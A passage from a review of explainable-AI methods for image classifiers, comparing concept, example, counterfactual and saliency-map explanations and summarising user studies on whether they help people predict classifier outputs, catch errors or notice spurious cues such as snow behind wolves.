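Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts grounded in this way may reduce the influence of accidental background features on explanations. This is a disadvantage for a user checking whether the classifier relies on the background. A language model asked about wolves may never propose snow as a concept, and the coverage filter favours parts of the animal.

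*FaCT* takes a different approach and builds the concepts into the classifier. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features out of a dictionary of thousands. It exists because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The rest of the classifier works only from the rewritten version, and its layers have a special form that lets the label's score break down exactly:

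score = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + …

The classifier's score is a sum of contributions from individual features, so the explanation is faithful by construction. In one photograph of a school bus, a feature for yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. Users can trace each feature back to the pixels that activated it, but the features are only numbered, so someone still has to work out what each one represents. This design reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

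### Can people name the concepts?

Elisha and colleagues showed 58 participants a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example pictures matched it. Participants chose correctly 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% for ACE and 34.32% for MCD, two earlier methods. Guessing would score 20%. The task shows that participants could see what the examples had in common with the highlighted area. But they did not have to name the concept, and two people could choose the same set for different reasons.

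Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable features were on a five-point scale, based on ten pictures that strongly activated each one. Volunteers rated FaCT's features well above the ordinary units of a similar network. For some features, one group saw only the pictures and another also saw maps of the pixels that had activated the feature. Ratings for features from early layers were about half a point higher with the maps. But this comparison covers features that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps, and items chosen for low scores tend to score higher when rated again anyway.

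Software can suggest names for a classifier's features, with mixed success. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied a naming tool to six features behind their classifier's decision to label a basketball photograph "volleyball". For each feature, they report the best of the tool's top three suggestions. "Balls", "jerseys", "volleyball" and "basketball" fit well enough. But the tool suggested "rugby" for the feature that the researchers describe as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for the one they describe as limbs.

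The smallest and most demanding test was in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), which showed 16 people pictures that activated one of two features from a sparse autoencoder. Most people correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water". Participants then predicted how active the feature would be in each part of new pictures. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is perfect. A language model working from written captions of the picture parts reached 0.66 and 0.88. Six of the new pictures did not activate the feature at all, and only seven of the 16 people recognised all or almost all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions.

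So people can often name a feature without knowing where it begins and ends. These two features were probably easier than most. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, the language model's average score never exceeded 0.43, although this was on a finer scale. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the usual automatic measures of how interpretable features are mostly did not agree with one another or with this score.

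Some concepts extracted from a classifier have no good name. Li and colleagues trained a small network to reduce a bird classifier's activity to a few concepts. One of these marked the red spot on the head of male downy woodpeckers but a different area on females. Either cue was enough for the label, so training didn't require the network to represent them separately. A user who learned "red spot" from the pictures of males would misunderstand the concept.

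### Similar and representative examples

An example-based explanation shows users cases the model has handled that the network represents as similar to the new one. In the nearest-neighbour method, the software compares the network's activity in a late layer for the new picture with its activity for every training picture, then displays the closest few with their labels. If an analyst's clip of two trucks brings up five clips of gravel yards, she learns that the network represents her clip and the gravel yards similarly. She still has to guess which shared feature made them neighbours, because the software displays only the result of the comparison.

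Some networks have built-in prototypes, which are cases that each represent a whole group. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues presented in *This Looks Like That* (2019), compares parts of a new picture with learned parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to get each label's score. The user sees the matched patches in pairs, such as the wings of two birds. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment. For example, noise too faint to notice could make a head match a belly. The pairs are part of the calculation, but the network may have matched them for a different reason than the one a person sees.

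Bayesian teaching chooses examples for their effect on the viewer. Yang and Shafto (2017) proposed it for explaining AI systems, and a Rutgers University team developed it in DARPA's program. The method treats the user as a learner who revises her beliefs in the light of evidence, and gives each possible set of examples D a probability:

P(D | rule) ∝ P_learner(rule | D) × P(D)

The first term on the right is how strongly the learner would believe in the model's actual rule after seeing D. The second is how likely the teacher was to pick D to begin with.

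Suppose a classifier calls any animal on snow a wolf. A learner thinks the classifier is equally likely to use the snow or the muzzle, and she expects it to follow its rule 90% of the time. A wolf on snow labelled "wolf" fits both rules, so her belief in the snow rule stays at 50%. A husky on snow labelled "wolf" raises it to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If these are the only two examples and P(D) is the same for both, the method picks the husky with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), about 64%. Nearest neighbours would probably never single out the husky.

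For a deep network, the software instead simulates a learner and searches for examples that lead the simulated learner to the network's label. The quality of the chosen examples depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would have changed the output, and so explains why the classifier gave one label rather than another.

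Searching for the smallest pixel change that flips an image's label does not give users a useful explanation, because a network's label can flip after changes too small for anybody to see. The user would see two apparently identical photographs. Li and colleagues explain that such changes produce pictures unlike the natural images the network was trained on, and that its behaviour on those pictures is unpredictable. The same problem affects some saliency maps. When the researchers had software search for the mask that lowered a label's score most, it tended to find masks that broke up the important features without covering them. They improved the results by also requiring the selected region to restore the score when the rest of the picture was blurred.

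One remedy is to use pieces of real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take two pictures with different labels and search for the smallest set of regions in the first that, when replaced with regions from the second, changes the network's label to that of the second. The user sees both pictures with the matching regions marked, such as the wings of two birds. The swap takes place in the network's feature maps, so there is no picture of the resulting bird. Another remedy is to train an image generator to redraw the whole picture. The result looks natural, but the generator may change the lighting or the background along with the beak, and the user cannot tell which change mattered.

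A third remedy describes the change in named features. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest set of features to add or remove. To turn a goat into a sheep, the system would add wool and remove the beard and horns. It then explains in a sentence that the picture is a goat because it has a beard and horns and lacks wool. This is easy to follow, and unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, it can mention something missing from the picture. But it depends on the names being right, as the woodpecker example shows.

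### Written justifications

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write a sentence explaining each label a bird classifier assigns. The network receives features of the picture and the predicted label. It learned from people's written descriptions of bird photographs, and training rewarded it for details that distinguish one species from others. For example, the user reads that a bird belongs to a certain species because of its long white neck and red eye.

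Such a sentence can be persuasive but unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. The model that writes it also receives the classifier's label as input, so when the label is wrong, the model is likely to mention features typical of the wrong species. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) that such systems could mention features that were not in the picture, and added a component that checks each phrase against the picture. This check makes the sentence more likely to describe the bird correctly, but the sentence could still misrepresent how the classifier chose its label.

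Li and colleagues avoided human language in their explanations for a related reason. People and networks may reach a label in different ways, so describing the network's process in human terms could mislead. They also hoped that people might learn things from networks that they had no words for yet. Text can be more faithful if software fills in a template from measured contributions, such as FaCT's. The weights in the sentence are then correct, and only the concept names can be wrong.

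### On the screen

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 146 papers on how systems present explanations. Visual explanations appeared 76 times and written ones 50 times, and heatmaps were the most common graphic. The review suggests that the dominance of visual explanations may mean they are easier to interpret, but popularity among designers is poor evidence of that. Its design advice also comes mostly from systems that used data other than images. Only 26 systems used images and six used video, compared with 61 that used tables.

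The design of even a simple overlay affects what the user takes from it. A strong colour hides the part of the picture she most needs to inspect, so it helps if she can fade the map or switch it off. Many programs rescale each map to make its highest value bright red. In the two-by-two example, a map with a peak of 0.02 would then look the same as the one with a peak of 2.

Confidence values need similar care. Cappuccio and colleagues report advice to display the model's confidence, its uncertainty and its past error rates, so that users can judge its reliability. The 0.93 beside "cat" in Gunning and Aha's sketch is the network's own score. Users can read it as a 93% chance of being right only if someone has checked that answers with this score are right about 93% of the time. The score also depends on the list of labels, because most classifiers' scores must add up to 100% across that list,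 even when the picture shows nothing on it.

Showing users the rival labels lets them see when a decision was close, as it was between two kinds of guitar in the dog and guitar photograph. For the misclassified basketball game, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues listed which concepts supported both "basketball" and "volleyball" and which supported only one. Balls, jerseys and limbs supported both, which a heatmap for the winning label would not have shown.

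All this is too much for one screen, so the review usually recommends starting with a summary and letting users open further detail, with the depth suited to their expertise. The review included 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. Li and colleagues built a display of several sufficient regions, linked to show how the confidence changed as patches were removed. With the first version, users took 140% longer than with no explanation, and their predictions did not improve. They spent much of the time comparing patches by eye. To guide them, the researchers added interactive arrows that pointed to the pictures most like the one in question. Response times fell by 30%, and accuracy rose from 66% to 86%.

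The other way to limit what users see is to let them ask questions. Users of the system built by Akula and colleagues can ask factual questions about the scene and "why" questions about the classifier. The system keeps an estimate of what each user already understands and uses it to choose the rival label. For a picture labelled "woman", it offers a comparison with "deer" if the user doubts that the classifier can recognise people at all, or with "man" if the user doubts only that it can tell women from men. With thousands of labels, nobody could go through every pair, so some selection is unavoidable. If the estimate is wrong, the user can still ask another question, which a static heatmap does not allow.

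## Do explanations help people predict an image classifier or catch its errors?

Explanations have improved people's performance in some experiments, made no difference in others and made it worse in a few. Some experiments used forward simulation, in which participants predict the classifier's output. Others showed participants the classifier's label and asked whether it was correct. Someone who knows birds can catch a wrong label without knowing how the classifier works, so catching errors shows that people make good decisions but not necessarily that they understand the classifier.

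### Maps that look right when the answer is wrong

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested whether saliency maps help people make sense of a classifier's mistakes. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk a photograph with its correct label, told them that a classifier had mislabelled it, and asked which of five wrong labels the classifier had chosen. Four of the five were random picks from ImageNet's thousand labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps. One came from Grad-CAM and one from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. The other three came from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a region of a given size that is enough to preserve the classifier's output.

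In the better controlled of the two experiments, five workers saw each of 200 photographs with the maps and five different workers saw it without them. Workers guessed the wrong label 63% of the time with maps and 73% without. The other experiment had a similar result, 73% with maps and 81% without, but it used different photographs for the two conditions and most workers took part in both.

Random guessing would score 20%, so people were good at this task without help. They could presumably pick the option that most resembled something in the picture. Shen and Huang judged that in 112 of the 200 photographs the classifier had confused two things that look alike. On these, workers scored 84% without maps and 66% with them, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The maps may have drawn people away from a sensible guess, though the experiment did not test that. When the classifier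 seemed to have picked out the wrong object or only part of the right one, workers with maps did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Workers may also have found five maps at once harder to use than one good map.

In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about a picture. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether such a model would answer correctly. Participants were right 57.18% of the time without explanations and 56.87% with an attention map, which shows how heavily the model weighted each part of the picture.

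Participants expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the part of the picture that a person would look at. Ray and colleagues compared the maps with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so this cue was almost useless for predicting whether an answer was correct. In one example, the map correctly highlights a dump truck, but the model misidentifies it as a pickup.

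Ray and colleagues then trained a small extra network to predict when the model would fail, and used Grad-CAM to mark the regions behind each prediction of failure. With these "error maps" and better-chosen attention maps, participants' accuracy rose to about 60%. In one version, participants got better at spotting wrong answers (from 49% to 60%) but worse at recognising right ones (from 64% to 60%). The extra network's predictions were right about 70% of the time, so showing them to participants would probably have helped more than the maps did.

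*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each and similarly found that participants tended to believe the classifier's predictions. In one task, participants saw a bird classifier's explanation for a prediction, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. With ProtoPNet's pairs of matching image patches, the figures were 73% and 54%.

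In a harder version, participants saw four possible predictions side by side, each with its own explanation. With Grad-CAM, they picked the correct one 71% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which prediction the classifier had made, participants answered correctly for 54% of its wrong predictions. The maps gave participants some idea of what the classifier had predicted, but didn't help them see when the prediction was wrong.

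Even a simple explanation could be hard to read. BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of a picture, always predicts the label whose heatmap shows the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest of four heatmaps to predict its output. For pictures of birds, they predicted it correctly 50% of the time when BagNet was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong.

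Kim and colleagues hid the species names, so a group without explanations would have had no basis for its answers. They therefore compared their results with guessing. Their figures show how much people can learn from an explanation alone, not how much it adds to what they already know.

### Showing similar pictures

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared saliency maps with examples. They showed 320 lay people photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half saw general ImageNet photographs, and the rest saw photographs of dogs, which the classifier had to sort by breed.

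Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, or the three nearest neighbours among training pictures with the predicted label. As a control, one group saw a heatmap of whatever object stood out in the photograph, made without the classifier.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
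| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the unrelated heatmap. On dogs, people shown neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. None of these scores is impressive, because two thirds of the pictures in the pool had wrong labels. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is more than any group scored on dogs.

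The harm that neighbours did on dogs depended on adversarial pictures, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. These made up half of the mislabelled pictures. Their neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, such as a mountain dog beside a Gordon setter, and people tended to accept the wrong label. When Nguyen and colleagues left the adversarial pictures out and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in practice, neighbours were the best explanation for dogs too. People with neighbours scored 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 50%. People with heatmaps or confidence scores alone did worse than the rule.

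On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people with the best heatmaps scored 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people with only the confidence score. But people shown a heatmap unrelated to the classifier also improved, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from explaining the classifier.

Neighbours are useful because people can compare them with the picture. If the classifier labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", the user sees three lorikeets with different markings and can reject the label without having heard of either bird. She may still learn little about why the classifier chose that label. Among eleven machine-learning researchers, the six who used neighbours also did better (76.7%) than the five who used Grad-CAM (68.0%), though these groups are small.

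In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people predicted whether a classifier would label a photograph as baseball or not, and learned the answer after each one. After an initial round of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, which could come from either class. In the last round, people who saw the neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who didn't.

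The difference was statistically significant but has limited practical value. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so a participant who always named the true class would score 14. People without neighbours did worse than that, and people with neighbours did barely better. Neighbours helped when most of them matched the classifier's label and hurt otherwise, which suggests that participants often chose the majority label among the neighbours.

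Seeing neighbours also made people worse at classifying the photographs themselves. That group classified 98.9% of the photographs correctly before the neighbours appeared and about 93% afterwards, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, 56% of people with neighbours gave the right class, compared with 99% of people without. An analyst using such a display might start making some of the same mistakes as her software.

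*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested a combination of examples and saliency maps with seven radiology residents and a medical student. A network looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The participants diagnosed each X-ray themselves, then studied four training X-rays chosen by Bayesian teaching, two that the network had diagnosed correctly and two that it had misdiagnosed. After seeing the network's saliency map for the new X-ray, they predicted the network's diagnosis. On average, they predicted correctly for six of eight X-rays, though the researchers had chosen the X-rays so that the network was wrong on half of them. Their predictions followed the network's output even after a statistical adjustment for their own diagnoses.

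Nobody in the experiment made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. The saliency map also nearly gave away the network's diagnosis. It showed the probability of pneumothorax that the network gives each pixel, and the network makes its diagnosis from the pixels with high values, so a large bright patch pointed to a positive diagnosis. On a slide for DARPA, Turek says that the radiologists predicted the algorithm better than the condition, but they diagnosed the condition before they saw the map and predicted the algorithm afterwards.

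### Learning how a classifier decides

The best evidence that saliency maps can help comes from forward-simulation tests by Colin and colleagues, which included three tasks with about 240 participants each.

One task used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. After 15 training pictures, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its labels, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no explanations. Over the whole task, Grad-CAM's utility score was 1.34, where 1 means no benefit. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. When the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad scored highest, both at 1.13. Grad-CAM scored 1.10, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

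For the last task, Colin and colleagues chose kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. No method scored above 1. Grad-CAM, the best method for wolves and huskies, had the lowest score, 0.90, but the differences among the groups were not significant.

Colin and colleagues looked for a reason and found that the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped. Faithfulness did not explain the pattern, as the earlier comparison with automatic scores showed. They also estimated the maps' complexity from how well they compressed as image files. Simpler maps were more useful for wolves and huskies, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

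Their explanation is that a saliency map shows where the important region is but not what matters about it. When one background is snow and the other is grass, people can work out what matters from the location alone. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to how pointed they are or how wide they are at the base. This is plausible and fits the results, but much of the pattern comes from differences between only three tasks. The fox task also differed in other ways, such as using a general-purpose classifier's ordinary mistakes.

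If the problem is missing information about "what", concept-based explanations should do better. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 465 participants in *VisionLogic*. Their system selects a few of the classifier's internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the picture to find the region that activates each one. People who used it predicted the classifier's output significantly better than people who used ACE or CRAFT, two older concept-based methods, both on images of wolves and huskies and on images of otters and beavers.

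Beating older explanations is an easier test than beating no explanation. ACE's utility score on wolves and huskies was only 1.01, and on kit foxes and red foxes, no method helped people do better than the group without explanations. That group predicted between 84% and 89% of the classifier's labels, which left little room for improvement. So the fox result is weak evidence against concepts, but it also does not support the idea that concepts solve the problem Colin and colleagues identified.

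Akula and colleagues report the largest gain, using CX-ToM, which gives counterfactual explanations in terms of named features. People without a background in computer vision studied 25 pictures and then predicted the classifier's labels for eight new ones. Those shown CX-ToM's explanations scored 72.1%, compared with 49.7% for TCAV, 29.2% for Grad-CAM and 21.4% for no explanations.

Tailoring the comparisons to each user added little. People who saw the same kind of explanation without tailoring scored 69.1%, so most of the gain must have come from the explanations' content.

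The size of the gain is hard to trust. Each group of non-experts had only 12 people, and the researchers removed unclear concepts and explanations by hand. With eight test pictures, one answer changes a person's score by about 12 points, yet Akula and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.1 points for the CX-ToM group, which seems too small for such coarse scores. The CX-ToM group also scored highest among people who had trained image classifiers, with 74.5% against 28.1% without explanations, but those groups had five people each. The study suggests that naming features can help more than highlighting regions, but another team would need to repeat it with larger groups and unedited explanations.

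### Why the results differ

How much an explanation helps seems to depend on what it tells people. Saliency maps helped most when people could recognise the important feature as soon as they knew where to look. They helped least, or did harm, when people had to tell similar-looking things apart, as with the foxes and the look-alike errors in Shen and Huang's experiment. Naming the feature does not always solve this problem, since concept-based explanations also failed in the test with planted features.

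The difficulty of the task also matters. Turek reported that it has to be hard enough for people to need help, but the dog pictures show that it can be too hard. People who can't tell two breeds apart can't use three photographs of one breed to work out that the dog they are shown belongs to the other.

But explanations helped the participants in the leaf experiment even though they were not botanists. They only had to learn which features went with which output, and their score did not depend on whether the output was botanically correct. Lack of expertise is therefore a much bigger obstacle to catching a classifier's errors than to predicting its behaviour. The analyst with her video clips may find it easier to learn how the software behaves than to catch its errors.

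Practice probably helps too. Participants in the experiments by Colin, Glasgow, Akula and their colleagues saw the classifier's actual labels for many pictures before or during the test. Shen and Huang's workers had to interpret each set of maps without such training. But practice alone was not enough. People in the fox experiment practised as much as people in the wolf experiment, and Glasgow's participants without neighbours improved only from 12.0 to 12.8 out of 20 between the first and last rounds.

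Akula and colleagues also ran repeated sessions with eight people per group. Predictions improved faster with CX-ToM than with other explanations, up to about the fifth session, while the improvement with Grad-CAM was not significant. If that holds in larger studies, practice helps mainly when the explanation contains something to learn. These experiments did not test this directly by giving people the same explanations with and without feedback.

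### Newer models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers that are now old. Even the 2025 Geng study analysed networks from 2022 and earlier. Current vision-language models take both pictures and text as input and can explain their answers in fluent sentences, but few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to test whether people can predict these models' answers or catch their errors.

Other recent studies measure something other than whether people can predict a classifier or catch its errors. The matching task used by Elisha and colleagues, for example, tested concept recognition. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. The students reported what they felt they understood and did not have to predict anything.

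Vision-language models also have users who can't see the picture, such as blind people who ask for a description of their surroundings. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a model that wrongly says a photograph was taken at noon and cites a clock on a building and the lighting as evidence. A blind user can't check the clock, as a sighted user could, so she can't make the comparison that let Nguyen's participants reject a wrong label.

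## Do explanations show people that a classifier has learned the wrong thing?

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it. If every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow, a classifier can tell wolves from huskies by the snow. It will score well on test photographs from the same source but mislabel a wolf in a meadow as a husky. Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' faces.

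Accuracy figures don't reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious cue if the test data contain that cue too. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), horse pictures in one image-recognition challenge carried copyright tags, and neither the organizers nor the participants noticed for many years. The paper adds that, in the extreme case, an explanation for a single picture can reveal such a fault. Someone still has to look at the explanation and interpret it correctly.

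### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were right, and the other two were a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky".

The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

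This was an easy case. Nearly half of the students had thought of the snow before they saw any explanation, helped by two classifier mistakes that pointed to it. Snow also covers a large, separate part of the picture and has an obvious name. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, so they probably knew that classifiers can pick up accidental patterns. The study also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the same photographs twice. Colin and colleagues' wolf and husky task did have a control group, and its results suggest that heatmaps help with this kind of cue.

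### Five suspects

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) planted cues that were harder to spot. This appears to be the experiment with planted features that Colin and colleagues describe. The pictures show two kinds of abstract animal made of eight blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has the same pair moved outwards. In a narrow range of leg positions where both kinds are equally common, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, which made colour useful for telling them apart. They also gave most of the clear-cut Peekies cubic blocks and most of the clear-cut Stretchies rounded ones. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label.

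Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time to find out what the classifier had learned. Changing the legs flipped the label in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9% and background in 2.6%. The last two figures are close, so they also checked whether each change pushed the classifier's score in a consistent direction. A straight-line fit explained 93% of the variation in the score for legs, 75% for colour and 31% for shape, but less than 1% for background. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape mattered and that background and posture didn't.

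Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- The counterfactual display had rows in which one animal changed step by step as the classifier's score moved towards the other label.
- The concept display highlighted regions in example pictures for five concepts that software had extracted from the network.

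Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 of the 240 people who finished, for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Display | People | All five | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
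| Baseline | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

The baseline clearly beat the concepts, and its overall score did not differ significantly from the counterfactuals' score. The counterfactuals helped more people find the legs and the colour, though the researchers had not planned these separate comparisons. They also misled some people about the background, because the network that redrew the animals changed it slightly, by about 0.05 on a scale where the legs changed by 0.66. Twenty-one participants mentioned this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

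On every attribute, people who saw concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Anyone who marked everything as relevant would have scored 60%. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture, so a highlighted region cannot distinguish between them. One participant complained that every image had at least the whole animal highlighted. These concepts were also weak, since none had a correlation above 0.34 with the classifier's score. The result is therefore strong evidence against this way of displaying concepts, but weaker evidence against concept-based explanations in general.

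The exclusions may even make the explanations look more helpful than they were. Sixt and colleagues removed nine people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the more complicated displays confused people, the results leave out some of the most confused participants.

Participants' written reasons help explain why so many missed the colour. Some expected a relevant attribute to hold in every picture, so they ruled out colour after seeing one blue Stretchy. Most of these participants failed to find the cue. Classifiers usually rely on tendencies, so a user who looks for a strict rule can reject a correct suspicion.

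Unlike the analyst with her video clips, the participants did not have to think of colour themselves, because the questionnaire listed it among five attributes.

### When nobody names the cue

Some people notice a strange explanation and recommend the classifier anyway. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's labels and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Across the three kinds of saliency map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background.

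Most participants who assessed the background classifier said that the map did not highlight what they had expected, but they rejected it less firmly than classifiers with other faults, such as one trained on wrong labels. They judged those mainly by their visibly wrong predictions. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue may make no visible errors, because its labels are right as long as the cue holds. Since everyone saw maps, the study does not isolate how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

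A later experiment included a group without explanations and also varied whether people expected a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures for one label. They checked that the classifier had learned the cue with a score:

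spurious score = P(f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j)

Here f is the classifier and j is the label that goes with the cue. The score is the share of pictures with some other label that f reclassifies as j when the researchers add the cue. They counted a classifier as spurious if its score was above 0.85 and as normal if its score was below 0.1.

The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings. A lower rating for the spurious classifier is better.

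| Explanation | Uninformed: normal | Uninformed: spurious | Informed: normal | Informed: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for uninformed people, and that only TCAV led informed people to reject the spurious classifier. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because uninformed people with maps or concept scores rated the spurious classifier a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. But a median of 3 for the spurious classifier is closer to indifference than to rejection. One-point differences also may not mean much here, since informed people without explanations preferred the spurious classifier.

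These ratings also depend on both whether participants noticed a fault and whether they minded it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some participants who gave a 3 may have seen the cue and thought it harmless.

Heatmaps are also hard to act on because a user who sees a bright patch over the tag can't tell whether the classifier depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score on which two random images come close to 0. Similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across four methods for dog-breed classifiers that relied on the tag, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for classifiers that ignored it. With the blurred background, even maps of classifiers that relied on the blur scored no more than 0.35.

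*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general pessimism, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Its evidence comes from a way of scoring explanation methods, not from a test with users.

### Do people mind when the background repeats?

A concept-based explanation can also show a cue plainly without anyone objecting to it. In an experiment from *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026), 59 people assessed a simulated AI that classified pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not dangerous. The explanation for each decision was five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. The AI was using any feature that stayed the same in all five and ignoring any that varied.

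Müller and Klausing varied three features relevant to danger and one irrelevant feature, the scene background. In 128 trials, participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

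The "worse" in the title is the researchers' judgment, not the participants'. An AI that represents a scene too precisely, down to the background, may fail in a new place, so ratings should have been lower when the background repeated. They were slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Forty participants showed no preference of five points or more, 14 preferred a repeated background and five preferred a varied one. When the distance to the tracks varied, people on average favoured the repeated background. Yet the instruction video had warned them that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI can recognise other images.

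Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features mattered to danger, which is an easier question than what the AI used. People may then have ignored the background because it didn't matter to danger. They may also have wanted at least something to match when the AI got the distance wrong. Müller's earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), similarly found that people preferred precise concepts and did not distinguish useful generalisations from mistakes.

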